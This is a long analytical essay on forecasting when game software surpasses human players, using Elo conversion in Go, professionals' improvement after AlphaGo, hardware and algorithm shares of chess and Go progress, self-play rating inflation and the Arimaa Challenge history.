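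However, the conversion from ranks to Elo points changes with strength. In *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, a 2020 forum discussion, gennan and moha tried to work out by how much. From European tournament records, gennan estimated that a rank is worth about 50 Elo points around 10 kyu, 100 around 1 dan and 200 around 7 dan. Stronger players are more consistent, so the same difference in territory decides more of their games. If the Elo value of a rank keeps rising all the way to perfect play, three stones could be worth far more than 900 Elo points.

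The discussion then turned to whether this widening has a limit. A handicap stone is worth about 14 points of territory. Go scores are whole numbers, so the smallest possible loss is one point. Suppose White receives exactly enough compensation for moving second that two perfect players would draw. Against a perfect opponent, a player who plays perfectly in half of their games and loses one point in the other half will draw half and lose half. That player scores 25%, which makes them about 200 Elo points weaker than the perfect opponent, and loses an average of half a point of territory per game.

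On this account, half a point of territory is worth 200 Elo near perfect play. If the same Elo gap corresponds to more territory at lower levels, as moha assumed, a point is worth at most 400 Elo and a stone at most 5,600.

Another participant, lightvector, objected that the same reasoning fails in chess. It would limit the whole scale to 800 Elo points, because a game has only three results and therefore two steps between losing and winning, but about 1,400 points separate a decent casual player from the best humans, and programs are rated higher still. According to lightvector, the error is to count only mistakes that immediately change the result of perfect play. A slightly weakened position may still be a draw with perfect play but be harder to defend, and several small concessions can eventually lose the game.

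Go could work the same way within a single point of territory. In lightvector's simplified example, player A loses 0.1 fewer points per game to mistakes than player B, and this decides how the final score is rounded often enough for A to win 90% of their games. B has the same advantage over C, C over D, and D over E. Each step is worth about 380 Elo, so A is roughly 1,530 Elo above E, although their play differs by only 0.4 points. The proposed limit of 400 Elo per point would allow a gap of only 160 Elo for that difference.

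In reply, moha argued that points in Go do add up, at least approximately, whereas the numbers lightvector had given to wins, draws and losses in chess were arbitrary. Nobody in the discussion had data from players close enough to perfect to settle the disagreement. Lightvector thought that the Elo range of Go was probably finite, but that the last few points of territory could be worth much more than 400 Elo each.

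A forecast is safest when the gap, both rates of improvement and human headroom are all in the same unit. If headroom is in stones, the software's rate must be too. A program that gains 100 Elo points a year gains half a stone a year where a stone is worth 200 points, and a quarter of a stone where it is worth 400.

### What Go professionals learned after AlphaGo

Once programs were stronger than any human, researchers could use them to grade old games. Earlier programs were unsuitable because, as Shin, Kim and Kim point out, a program no better than the players cannot reliably judge their moves. The best evidence of how much human players can still improve therefore becomes available only after software has overtaken them, too late to help forecast when that will happen.

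Shin and colleagues graded 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, KataGo chose its best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The difference between the two estimates measures how much the professional's move lowered the chance of winning compared with KataGo's. The researchers then estimated how move quality varied by year, controlling for the player.

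The yearly estimates stayed fairly flat from 1950 to 2016, then rose clearly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the arrival of other superhuman programs in 2017. In the regression, ordinary moves improved by about 0.60 percentage points of winning chance. New moves, meaning those that created a sequence not found earlier in the database, improved by about 1.11 points. New moves had been about 0.61 points worse than ordinary ones before the programs arrived, and were about 0.09 points worse afterwards.

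Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. Losing 0.60 percentage points less on each of them would add roughly 18 points to a player's chance of winning against an opponent who had not improved. In an otherwise even game, that chance would rise from 50% to 68%, equivalent to about 130 Elo points. The true gain from better openings is probably smaller, because KataGo's estimates assume strong play for the rest of the game, and people often lose an opening advantage.

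Memorising the programs' moves does not explain the whole improvement. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by then 99% of games had diverged from every earlier sequence of moves. Professionals also replied better when their opponents had just departed from KataGo's line.

The flat yearly estimates before 2016 are good evidence that working professionals were not learning much better opening moves from year to year, but weaker evidence that the champions of 2015 were no better than those of 1950. The analysis controls for the player, so it tracks how the same people's moves changed over time. If each generation started out stronger than the last and then stayed at that level, the estimates could still look flat.

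Shin, Kim and Kim looked more closely at when the improvement happened. They used Leela Zero to evaluate 1.3 million moves played by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. Their measure, the Human-AI Gap, is the winning chance a player gives up by choosing a move other than the program's. It averaged 3.49 percentage points, with a median of 1.68. In the first 50 moves, the gap barely changed after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. It fell markedly only after October 2017, when Leela Zero became publicly available and players could try their own moves and see how a program would respond.

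South Korean players doing military service served as a comparison group because they had little time and no powerful computers with which to study the new programs. After the release of open-source programs, the gap fell by 0.278 percentage points more for players with access than for conscripts, with a standard error of 0.094. Between AlphaGo's win and that release, the difference was only 0.076 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Data on conscripts from before AlphaGo showed no sign that military service alone had made their moves worse. Over a longer stretch of the game, winners' average gap was 0.45 points smaller than losers'.

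The professionals showed no visible improvement in moves 51 to 140, although they gave up the most during part of that stretch. The authors suggest that players may have the most to gain by studying the middle of the game, or that positions there may be so complicated and varied that study does not help. If the second explanation is right, people can improve least in the part of the game where they are furthest from perfect play.

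A simpler measure, the share of moves on which people and a strong program disagree, exaggerates human error. Leech, in *A ceiling for human expertise*, notes that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, predicted only about half of professional moves, and argues that professionals therefore choose a worse move at least half the time. He acknowledges that treating moves as independent weakens the argument. Another problem is that many disagreements may hardly matter, since *The Human-AI Gap* reports that a quarter of the Korean professionals' moves lost 0.39 percentage points or less.

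Cerioli and colleagues studied how the complexity of professional Go games changed from 1980 to 2026. They represented each position as a network of stone groups and disputed areas, and used KataGo to estimate how strongly these depended on one another. They call the overall strength of these connections strategic tension, which is high when a single move can affect several unsettled parts of the board. In a sample of about 150 games per four-year period, tension rose over time (R² = 0.643, p = 0.002). It was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed high.

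The R² measures how well a straight line fits the periods, not how much games changed. Higher tension also doesn't mean stronger play. Among players from 18 kyu to 9 dan, tension falls as rank rises, because beginners create many untidy local fights. The authors interpret the rise among professionals as a change of style that made their play more like that of programs. The rise began around the time of early programs such as Crazy Stone, which were weaker than professionals. But the study has no comparison group like the Korean conscripts, so other changes in professional Go could also explain the rise. If weaker programs did influence people, some learning from software can happen before the crossover.

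The studies show that Go professionals still had room to improve after centuries of play, and that they made much of that improvement only with the help of stronger programs. They might eventually have found the same moves on their own, but their opening play had shown little measurable progress for decades. A forecaster in 2005 who assumed that professionals had almost no room to improve would have underestimated their distance from perfect play. Setting R near zero would still have worked well for the years before the crossover, because the players could not yet use most of that room.

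There is some evidence that stronger programs can extend human limits in chess too. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted patterns from AlphaZero's neural network that did not appear in human games, and showed examples to four top grandmasters. All four then became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in positions that used those patterns. This shows that the grandmasters could learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but the study had only four players and measured agreement with AlphaZero, so it does not show how many rating points the ideas were worth.

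### Did the best players improve?

A forecast depends on the best human players, but the studies of move quality report averages. The essayist Henrik Karlsson first read the graph from Shin and colleagues as showing that the weakest professionals had become better than the strongest pre-AlphaGo players within a few years. He later corrected this, because the band around the line showed the uncertainty of the average, not the range of professional players. The graph therefore could not show how the improvement was distributed among players.

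Karlsson also writes that about 40% of the improvement came from moves players could have memorised, but in the paper, 40% is the share of all moves that matched KataGo's choice.

The average could have risen because weaker professionals caught up while the top players gained little. The best players used to have the advantage of studying with one another, but programs gave everyone access to a teacher stronger than any human. Or the top players may have gained most, because they could make better use of the programs. Shin, Kim and Kim raise both possibilities and leave the question open. To estimate how much the top players can still improve, a researcher would need to repeat the analysis with only the top ten or twenty players of each year.

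### General improvement and learning one opponent

Human results against a program can improve without people becoming better at the game. Players may find a mistake the program keeps making, as they did with Bomb in Arimaa and later with KataGo in Go. Knowing about the mistake helps them against that program, but the advantage can disappear as soon as the programmer fixes it. Becoming better at the game helps against every opponent and leaves less room for further improvement.

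Some plans that players first discover as a way to beat one program also work against strong human players. Ratings among humans cannot show whether a plan has improved human play in general, because they may stay level if all the leading players learn it.

One way to separate general improvement from familiarity with a particular program is to keep old versions of two programs with different designs and let people practise against only one. Suppose that after a year the best players have gained 150 points against the program they practised with and 40 points against the other. The 40 points are the better estimate of general improvement, and the remaining 110 probably come from knowing the first program. A forecaster who uses all 150 points as the yearly rate of human improvement will predict a crossover that is too late, especially if the programmer is about to release a new version.

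## Estimating how fast software will improve

The crossover formulas also use s, the number of points software gains a year. The simplest estimate of s is the slope of past ratings, which has been about 40 to 50 Elo points a year for the best chess programs. That trend will continue only if its causes continue, so a forecaster also needs to know how much of the past gain came from faster computers and how much from better programs.

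### Hardware, algorithms and effort

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, tried to separate these two sources for chess and Go. Algorithmic progress, as her publisher the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defined it, means better performance from a fixed amount of hardware. The software rate is then

s = k/T + a,

where T is the number of years it takes for the program's computing power to double, k is the Elo gain from each doubling, and a is the yearly gain from better programs on unchanged hardware.

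Developer effort has no term of its own because it works through the other two. Programmers' work produces *a*, and money shortens *T* by paying for more computers. Effort can also change suddenly. Most of the Go programs on Grace's list came from individuals, pairs or university groups, so a program's progress could end if one person took a new job, or speed up enormously if a company put a full-time team on it.

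To estimate k, a tester can run one program at normal speed and at double speed and play both versions against other programs. To estimate a, the tester runs this year's and last year's best programs on the same computer. Effort is harder to measure. Robert Houdart alone developed Houdini, the top-rated chess program of 2013, but he credited much of its strength to ideas from two open-source programs, Stockfish and IPPOLIT. Counting only Houdart would leave out everyone whose work he used.

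### Strength and computing power in chess and Go

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared the ratings of past programs with the computing power they used. Their chess data run from 1957 to 2019 and cover games against people until 2006 and games between programs after that. For Go, they inferred each program's rating from its opponent's rank and the handicap. Their Go data start in 1990 because there was little information about earlier programs' hardware. For chess and Go separately, they fitted a straight line to Elo rating against the logarithm of computing power.

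| | Chess | Go |
|---|---:|---:|
| Data points | 31 | 104 |
| Elo gain per tenfold increase in computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Equivalent gain per doubling | 73 | 74 |
| Yearly growth in computing power | 38% | 95% |
| Average Elo gain a year | 37.6 | 84 |
| Variation in strength tied to computing power (R²) | 88% | 49% |

The gain per doubling is almost the same in both games. Go programs improved faster mainly because their computing power grew faster.

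Multiplying the gain by the growth in computing power gives about 34 points a year in chess and 71 in Go, or roughly 90% and 85% of the average yearly gains. The Go comparison is loose because the average of 84 points also covers programs from before 1990. R² measures how closely individual programs follow the line, so the R² of 49% for Go does not mean that half of its progress came from something other than computing power. Go programs were typically about 400 points away from the line, compared with 180 in chess.

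These figures overstate the effect of hardware alone. Algorithms improved over the same decades as computers, and the regression's estimate for computing power includes any improvement that happened alongside it. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that the share they attribute to computing power implicitly includes the changes in algorithms that programs needed to use the extra power. In chess, they also measured computing power in positions per second, which a programmer can raise by writing faster code. When planning its hardware, Deep Blue's team expected a tenfold increase in speed to add 200 points, or about 60 per doubling.

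Part of the growth in computing power came from higher spending. The cost of the computers used for chess peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997, then fell. For Go, it peaked in 2008, when the developers of the program MoGo used supercomputers, and again with AlphaGo in 2016. A forecaster who uses only the falling price of chips would miss these peaks.

### Grace's rates and her cautions

Grace found that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs about one stone a year over three decades. She thought hardware could account for around half of the progress in each game, but called the chess estimates very noisy. In experiments with three Go programs, each doubling of computing speed added roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher speeds.

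Ratings of early Go programs are unreliable. Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program, warned Grace that most programs had no rating before they began playing on the online server KGS, because they rarely entered human tournaments. On KGS, programmers could use any hardware they liked and tended to bring better machines to more important events, so a higher tournament rating could come from a better program or from better hardware.

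Rating lists also change their methods. At the start of 2012, all the top programs on one chess list lost about 200 points, although the older software was still available and had not become weaker. Grace warns that people tend to report on problems where progress has been fast, so many published rates of progress are probably too high.

Some estimates of the hardware effect are circular. In a 1991 book on computer chess, David Levy and Monty Newborn supported a figure of 200 points per extra level of search by attributing all the progress between 1978 and 1989 to hardware. This assumes that better programming contributed nothing, which Grace found implausible. A contributor to the forum thread *Elo versus speed* believes the common rule of 50 to 70 points per doubling comes from the same book.

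### Old programs on new computers

The effects of hardware and algorithms are hard to separate because some ideas only become useful on fast machines. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) proposed two matches to measure this. In the first, an old program runs on its original hardware, and the tester finds how little computing power a new program needs to match it. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the tester gives the old one more computing power until it catches up. If the new program's advantage is much larger in the second match, much of the progress came from adapting to bigger computers.

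Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The old version needed 32 times the computing power to match the new one. When he instead slowed the new version down to match the old one, it needed about a thirtieth of the old version's computing power, though he played only ten games. The two ratios are nearly equal, so adaptation probably mattered little over those eight years.

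A good desktop processor became about eight times faster over the same period, which made the old version 189 points stronger. The two versions are 379 points apart on the rating list CCRL, which rates programs on equivalent hardware, so that gap excludes the gain from faster processors. Adding the two gains gives 568 points, of which hardware contributed a third, rather than the half that Hippke concluded.

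Hippke also ran Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against the 2021 Stockfish on a modern processor. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest. He estimated from these results that Rebel's rating on modern hardware was 2689, up from 2415 on a 1990s Pentium. About 200 times the computing power added 274 points, or 23% of the 1,215 points between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on a modern computer.

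Hardware's share of the improvement depends on whether the program or the computer is upgraded first. Thompson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment suggesting that a modern program could have reached Kasparov's level on a desktop computer from 1994. If his level is taken as a rating of about 2850, installing the modern program first adds about 435 points, and the faster computer then adds 780. Hardware's share rises from 23% to about 64%, because the modern program gains much more from the extra speed than the old one does. These are rough figures from different rating lists, but they show why no single percentage can describe the split between hardware and software over 25 years.

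### From doubling time to points a year

Suppose that a chess program's computing power grows by 38% a year, as in Thompson and colleagues' data. It doubles every 2.15 years. If each doubling adds 60 points, hardware contributes

60/2.15 ≈ 28 points a year.

If past ratings rose by 50 points a year, faster hardware contributed 28 of those points and better programs contributed the other 22. If each doubling of computing power added only 30 points, hardware would account for 14 points a year and better programs for 36.

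Estimating hardware and programming gains separately matters when one of them stops. If software trails by 300 points and humans don't improve, it catches up in 6 years at the full rate. It takes almost 11 years if computers keep getting faster but nobody works on the program, and almost 14 if programmers keep working but the contest hardware stays the same.

A forecaster who uses the regression's 73 points per doubling should not add the 22 points for better programs. The regression already includes some of the programmers' work, so adding the two figures would count that work twice.

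The gain per doubling also shrinks as programs get faster. In a comment on Christiano's question, Hippke put it at about 300 points at very low computing power and about 30 after some ten doublings. The forecaster should therefore measure k near the program's present strength and lower it for later years. If k starts at 60 and falls by 10% with each doubling, five doublings add 246 points, compared with 300 if k stays constant.

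### Jumps and plateaus

A new method often delivers most of its gain at once, which a straight line through past ratings can hide. In the Ing Challenge, Go programs played strong teenagers for prizes at smaller and smaller handicaps. According to Grace, the record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but did not change over another three years. The average improvement was a little under a stone a year. Some of the unevenness came from the rules, which only allowed the record to improve in steps of two stones.

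Chess software improved more smoothly, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* identifies a jump in 2008 equal to four years of normal progress. The Swedish rating list had moved to faster computers just as a new version of Rybka took the lead. Other lists also showed a large jump, even though their hardware had not changed, so Rybka itself must have improved a lot.

AlphaGo made a much larger jump. Silver and colleagues (2016) report that it won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, which corresponds to a lead of almost 1,100 Elo points. At 84 points a year, a lead that large would have taken 13 years to build. The earlier ratings did not indicate when such a jump would come.

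A plateau is also hard to interpret, because progress can resume after existing methods seem exhausted. Grace found no clear progress in chess between Rybka's jump in 2008 and her report in 2013. But Stockfish gained 379 points between 2013 and 2021 without faster hardware, or about 47 a year, which is close to the old rate.

The number of active developers helps to show whether a method is exhausted or people have just stopped working on the game. Active developers are people who have released a stronger version in the past year or seriously tried to. If there are only one or two, a plateau is weak evidence that the method is exhausted. Exhaustion is more likely if there are twenty and none of them can make progress.

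The age of the winning program is also evidence of how fast software will improve. Bomb, for example, won Arimaa championships in years when its programmer had left it unchanged. If an old, unchanged program keeps winning against many serious new entries, people have tried to improve on it and failed, but if it wins because hardly anyone else enters, nobody has really tested whether a better program is possible.

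The remaining check is to run the same program on faster hardware. If doubling the speed still adds 50 points, deeper search helps, and a programmer who makes the search more efficient could get a similar gain on the old computer. If doubling the speed adds almost nothing, the program is probably limited by how well it evaluates positions, and further progress needs a new idea.

In 2013, the first two checks would have wrongly suggested that chess programs had little room left to improve, because ratings had stalled even though developers were active and Rybka no longer held the lead. The hardware check was a better guide, since doubling the number of processors still added 30 to 60 rating points.

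If people have stopped working on the game, the forecaster should lower *a* for now but raise the probability of a jump, since a prize or a new team could quickly produce gains. If the method is exhausted, *a* should stay near zero until someone finds a new one. In either case, faster hardware can keep adding points for as long as the program benefits from it.

### How human and software progress affect each other

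Programmers can build what players discover into their programs. Suppose that software gains 60 points a year without help from players, and that players gain 50. If players lead by 300 points, software overtakes them in 30 years. If programmers can transfer half of the players' gains to the program, software gains 85 points a year and overtakes them in less than 9 years.

Players also learn from programs. If players pick up a fifth of what software gains, while programmers still transfer half of what players gain into software, the two effects reinforce each other. Software then gains about 94 points a year and players about 69, and software overtakes players in almost 12 years. These fractions are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured them for any game.

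Programs can also learn directly from human games, without a programmer needing to understand the ideas in them. The versions of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui and then Lee Sedol trained on hundreds of thousands of games by skilled players (Okun, 2017, *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient*). New games have no such collection, so this method helps software more in old games.

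Self-play removes most of this dependence. The program plays against itself, then adjusts its evaluation to predict the winners and its choice of moves to match the results of its search. The improved program produces better games for the next round of training. The next version, AlphaGo Master, trained on games that earlier versions had played against themselves, although those versions had learned from people. AlphaGo Zero started from the rules alone. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that AlphaGo Zero had discovered previously unknown corner sequences and came to favor them.

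So software no longer has to wait for human players to discover something. The lack of expert play in a young game does not slow the program either, although human players may still have a lot of room to improve. The program's progress depends mainly on how much computing power someone is willing to use for training. The regressions of Thompson and colleagues do not measure this relationship, because they use the speed of the computers and programs rather than the total computation used for training. Master was stronger than the previous version, yet it needed only a tenth of the computation during play.

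Self-play also makes the number of developers a less useful check. Cohen-Solal (2025) reports in *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* that general-purpose learning programs have replaced specialised ones as champions at the Computer Olympiad, an annual contest between game programs. His program, Athénan, won 16 gold medals there in 2023. Software for a game that nobody has worked on for years can therefore improve suddenly when a team adds the game to a general-purpose program, and the past ratings of hand-written programs are little help in predicting when that will happen.

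### Why self-play ratings overstate progress

Developers often measure progress by playing a new version against an older one, but the resulting Elo gains are usually too large to use as s. In the Stockfish team's tests, the 2021 version was 631 points stronger than the 2013 version, two-thirds more than the 379 points on CCRL, where the program faces many different opponents. The FAQ of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learns by self-play, warns that self-play exaggerates gains compared with games against other programs.

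The Go program Leela Zero had a similar problem. In the forum thread *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, a contributor asked why the project's scale gave ELF v0, a program that never changed, two ratings 882 points apart. Taken literally, that gap meant ELF would score over 99% against itself. The user Uberdude explained that ELF's rating came from matches against whichever version of Leela Zero was current, and that those versions' ratings had become inflated.

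One likely reason for the inflation is that successive versions play alike. They reach similar positions, and the new version is often better at what the old one gets wrong. Other opponents lead the game into different positions, where the same improvement matters less. A self-play scale also adds up the gains from every version, so if each of 40 versions gains 10 points but appears to gain 15, the scale rises by 600 points instead of 400.

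Selecting versions by their test results can add to the problem. A rating difference measured over 400 games has a standard error of about 17 points, so a version that is no stronger than the last will appear at least 17 points better about one time in six. If developers keep the versions that win their test matches and add up the measured gains, the total will include some luck.

Games against people can differ even more, because people play differently from programs. According to Okun, AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, said that each of the two later versions could give its predecessor a three-stone handicap, but warned that this might not be equivalent to the same handicap against humans. Professionals suggested that AlphaGo plays too slowly when ahead, the same problem Vargo suspected in Leela Zero.

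*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses a match between two versions of AlphaGo to support its date for the crossover. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. Grace reasoned that AlphaGo Zero would win more than half its games against Ke if the older version would have won more than 11% of its own. If the 363-point Elo lead implied by the match was inflated as much as Stockfish's, that threshold rises to about 22%. Grace's conclusion probably still holds, because the older version had already beaten Ke, but the same correction can matter a great deal when software and human players are close in strength.

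In the invented game with a 300-point gap, software gained 100 points a year and humans gained 50, so the crossover came after 6 years. If the 100 points were measured in self-play and only 60 of them carry over to games against people, as the Stockfish figures would suggest, the crossover comes after 30 years. The safest estimate of s therefore comes from the program's results against people. If there are too few, a forecaster can test the program against a varied group of unrelated programs whose strength against humans is already known.

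## Checking the method on Arimaa, 2002 to 2015

The official Arimaa site lists the score of every Challenge match from 2004 to 2015, so a forecaster can check the method against twelve years of games between people and programs. During those years, several people also said how long they thought humans would stay ahead, or why.

### Fotland's forecast and a fixed yardstick

In early 2003, Fotland expected to win the prize with Bomb because people had barely explored the game. According to an anonymous wikibook on Arimaa, Syed doubled the prize for the first year, but the official rules (Arimaa, *Omar Syed vs bot_Bomb*) and the press release after the match (PRWeb, *Humans Regain Victory in Man vs. Machine Match*, 2004) both list it as $10,000.

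Fotland left the May 2003 version of Bomb on the Arimaa site under another name, which gives a fixed point for measuring other players. In May 2003, that version ranked above every human. By the time Fotland wrote his 2004 paper, the current Bomb was about 225 points stronger than the May version, and the top human was 125 points above the current Bomb. The best human play had therefore gained at least 350 points in about a year, while the program had gained about 225. Some of the human gain may have come from learning how Bomb played, since it was the strongest program on the site, about 400 points above the next one, Occam.

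With these figures, the formula for two steady rates gives a gap that grows by 125 points a year and no crossover. The formula with finite human headroom puts the crossover within five years, by 2009, if the best humans could still gain 1,000 points and software kept gaining 225 a year. Both answers were wrong. Humans could not keep gaining 350 points a year, and Bomb stopped improving once Fotland stopped working on it after 2005.

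### Two matches against Bomb

The 2004 rules helped the human defender, Syed, adapt. The match had eight games, one a day over two weeks, and he could study each game before playing the next. Fotland could not change his program, Bomb, from the play-offs until the end of the match, although programs were allowed to modify themselves. Programs also had to be available for public play after the match so that the following year's players could practise against them. Syed won 8–0, but Fotland writes that none of the games was easy. They lasted about 55 moves on average, compared with 30 to 40 in a typical game.

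Before the 2005 match, Heinemann's rating was 55 points higher than Bomb's. By the Elo formula, he could expect to score about 58%, or 4.6 points out of 8, but he scored 7. A 7–1 result corresponds to a lead of about 340 points. With only eight games, though, that estimate is very rough. A player with a 58% chance of winning each game has about a 9% chance of winning at least seven out of eight, and a 7–1 result is compatible with any lead from zero to about 1,000 points.

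Both matches together are harder to explain by luck. If the ratings were right, Syed had about a 4% chance of winning all eight of his games, so the chance of both results was about 1 in 300. More likely, Bomb's rating overstated how well it would do in a match. Bomb had earned it against many players on the site, including weak ones who did not know how to exploit its mistakes, whereas the defenders were strong players with time to study it.

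The forecast depends heavily on which gap is used. If software gains 50 points a year on human players, it closes a 55-point gap in about one year and a 340-point gap in almost seven.

### How people kept beating the same program

One early human plan against Bomb was to take its camel hostage. The player's elephant pulls the camel next to a trap on the player's side of the board and threatens to capture it there. Bomb then has to keep its elephant beside the trap to save the camel. With both elephants busy and Bomb's camel stuck, the player's camel becomes the strongest free piece and can win material elsewhere. Wu describes such hostages as a common pattern in Arimaa strategy.

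As a partial defence, Fotland had given Bomb small bonuses, about a tenth of the value of the first rabbit lost, for keeping its camel away from the enemy elephant. These stopped strong players from dragging the camel away in the opening, but he did not consider them a general solution.

The fourth game of the 2004 match shows a related weakness. By move 7, Syed had pulled one of Bomb's horses onto a trap, and Bomb's elephant had to stay beside the horse to prevent its capture. Bomb's evaluation rated the position acceptable because Syed needed more pieces to hold the horse there. But Syed could move his elephant away at any time to attack Bomb's camel, while his own camel was free to move. Bomb immobilised Syed's elephant twice later in the game and still lost.

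Players later added attacks that sent an elephant and a horse to one of the opponent's home traps. The defending camel cannot safely approach the attacking elephant, so only the defending elephant can drive the horse away, and it may not be able to protect every threatened piece.

An active programmer could have changed the evaluation to counter each new plan before the next year's match, but Bomb still used its 2005 evaluation.

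### The match record

The score of every match was as follows.

| Year | Human wins | Program wins |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2004 | 8 | 0 |
| 2005 | 7 | 1 |
| 2006 | 8 | 1 |
| 2007 | 8 | 1 |
| 2008 | 9 | 0 |
| 2009 | 7 | 2 |
| 2010 | 6 | 3 |
| 2011 | 8 | 1 |
| 2012 | 6 | 3 |
| 2013 | 8 | 1 |
| 2014 | 7 | 2 |
| 2015 | 2 | 7 |

Single matches are too short to show a trend, but grouping them gives a rough estimate of the gap.

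| Period | Human wins | Games | Human score | Implied gap in Elo points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2004–2009 | 47 | 52 | 90% | 389 |
| 2010–2014 | 35 | 45 | 78% | 218 |
| 2015 | 2 | 9 | 22% | −218 |

The gap appears to have narrowed by about 170 points between the first two periods. If it had not narrowed, a drop this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Some of the human losses came in games where the defender gave a handicap, so these scores understate the gap in even games.

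They may also understate how far ahead the very best humans were. Juhnke pointed out on Wikipedia in March 2010 that Jan Macura, one of the 2009 defenders, had beaten the champion program 2–1 although his rating was 500 points below the human world champion's. Three games are weak evidence of Macura's strength relative to the program, but the defenders' results clearly did not measure the gap between the program and the best human.

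Juhnke also had evidence that programs were catching up. He had once beaten the top eight programs at the same time with the clocks running, which left him about an eighth of the thinking time for each game. By March 2010, he claimed only that he could beat the top four this way and acknowledged that the gap had narrowed.

A forecaster at the end of 2014 could have extended the trend in the match scores. The midpoints of the two periods are five and a half years apart, so the gap was closing by about 31 points a year. At that rate, it would have fallen from 218 points in 2012 to zero in 2019, and software would have reached the 150-point lead it needed for an even chance at the prize around 2024. A program won the prize in April 2015, so the straight-line forecast was four years late for the crossover and about nine years late for the prize.

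### What Bomb's titles concealed

Fotland (2015) recalls that Bomb won the first five computer championships and then lost to the humans five times in a row. It won the last three of those titles, from 2006 to 2008, after he had stopped working on it. A forecaster who used the champion's improvement to estimate how fast software was improving would have gotten a rate near zero for those years.

Some evidence suggests that Bomb was hard to beat. Its rivals included Clueless, by Jeff Bacher, and GnoBot, by Toby Hudson. According to Juhnke, Bacher had written a world champion program for the board game Octi and Hudson one for rock-paper-scissors. Wu says that even in 2015 people regarded overtaking Bomb as a notable achievement for a new developer. But developers had little financial incentive to try. First prize in the computer championship was $500 in Arimaa's 2005 announcement and $200 in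 the one for 2008, and a program still had to beat the human defenders to win the main prize.

Wu's own program, Sharp, shows how fast software could improve when someone kept working on it. Sharp came second to Bomb in 2008, and that year's version has a site rating of 1513 at two minutes a move. The 2010 version is rated 2035, which is 522 points higher. Part of this gain was catching up, because a newcomer can copy what earlier programmers have published. From 2010 to 2014 the rating rose by only 137 points, or about 34 a year.

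Bomb entered the 2005 event rated 1906, and Sharp was rated 2035 in 2010, a gain of 26 points a year. From 2010 to 2015 the rating rose from 2035 to 2487, a gain of 90 a year. These figures give only a rough idea of progress at the top, since the set of rated players changed over the decade and Sharp may not have been the best program in 2010. Even so, a forecaster who relied on the first five years would have badly underestimated progress in the next five.

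No one could have detected the problem from the match scores. From 2006 to 2008, humans beat the unchanged Bomb 25–2, which implies a lead of about 440 rating points. If Fotland had improved the program by 50 points a year over those three years, it would have been 150 points stronger in 2008. The expected human score would then have fallen from about 93% to 84%, or by less than one win in a nine-game match. But if the gap closes at 50 points a year, those 150 points bring the crossover three years closer.

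Human scores against Bomb, an unchanged program, are a poor measure of how fast humans were improving. Humans scored 94% in 2004 and 2005, and 93% from 2006 to 2008. They may still have been improving, because with a lead of 440 rating points, another 100 would have won them less than one extra game in 27. Systematic handicap games, with the human defenders giving up more material each year until the contest was even, would have been a better measure.

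### How Sharp improved so quickly

In Wu's tests against older versions, Sharp gained at least 200 points before the 2014 championship and about 400 more before the 2015 one. Its site rating rose less, by 55 points from 2012 to 2014 and 315 from 2014 to 2015, which fits the tendency of self-play to exaggerate gains. From the site ratings alone, Sharp would have seemed in 2014 to have almost stopped improving.

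The organisers had upgraded the match computer by 2015, which helped any program that could use the extra speed. The upgrade could have contributed to the rise in the site rating, but it does not explain the gains in self-play, because Wu estimated those with each version running on a single thread at fast testing speeds.

Much of the improvement came from choosing more carefully which moves to search. Wu had taken the first step in 2011, when he trained a model to predict the moves of expert players from several thousand of their games. The model describes each move by features, such as capturing a horse or defending a trap, and training assigns every feature a strength. Multiplying the strengths of a move's features gives the strength of the move, written γ. The predicted probability that an expert will play move j out of n legal moves is

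P(j) = γ(j)/(γ(1) + γ(2) + … + γ(n)).

If a position had only three moves, with strengths of 6, 3 and 1, the model would give them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Positions in Wu's test averaged about 16,600 legal moves. The expert's choice was among the model's top 1% of moves 81% of the time, and among the top 20% more than 99% of the time. Sharp could therefore search most of the other moves less deeply without much risk of missing a good one.

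This model took about a tenth of a second to rank the moves in one position. Sharp could use it on the position on the board, but it was too slow for the huge number of positions reached during the search. Before the 2015 championship, Wu wrote faster routines that generated the moves most likely to matter, such as dragging away an enemy piece next to a trap or rescuing a threatened piece. Together they produced about 3% of all legal moves. By Sharp's own evaluation, the best of these was on average worse than the expert's move by only about 6% of a rabbit's value. Adding the routines gained Sharp 80 points in self-play.

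The program could now search the remaining moves up to four steps less deeply. Strong chess programs already used this technique, called late move reduction, but Wu knew of no other Arimaa programmer who had made it work. The technique depends on trying good moves first, which is difficult in a game with so many moves. Some of the software's room to improve in Arimaa thus came from a chess technique that nobody had yet adapted.

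Changes to the evaluation added more in total than the new routines. Human players had long known that pieces belong near the enemy pieces they can most efficiently dominate, with camels near horses and horses near dogs. Older versions of Sharp had only a crude form of this rule, and replacing it with a proper one added nearly 80 points. A penalty for crowding strong pieces into one area added about 35 more.

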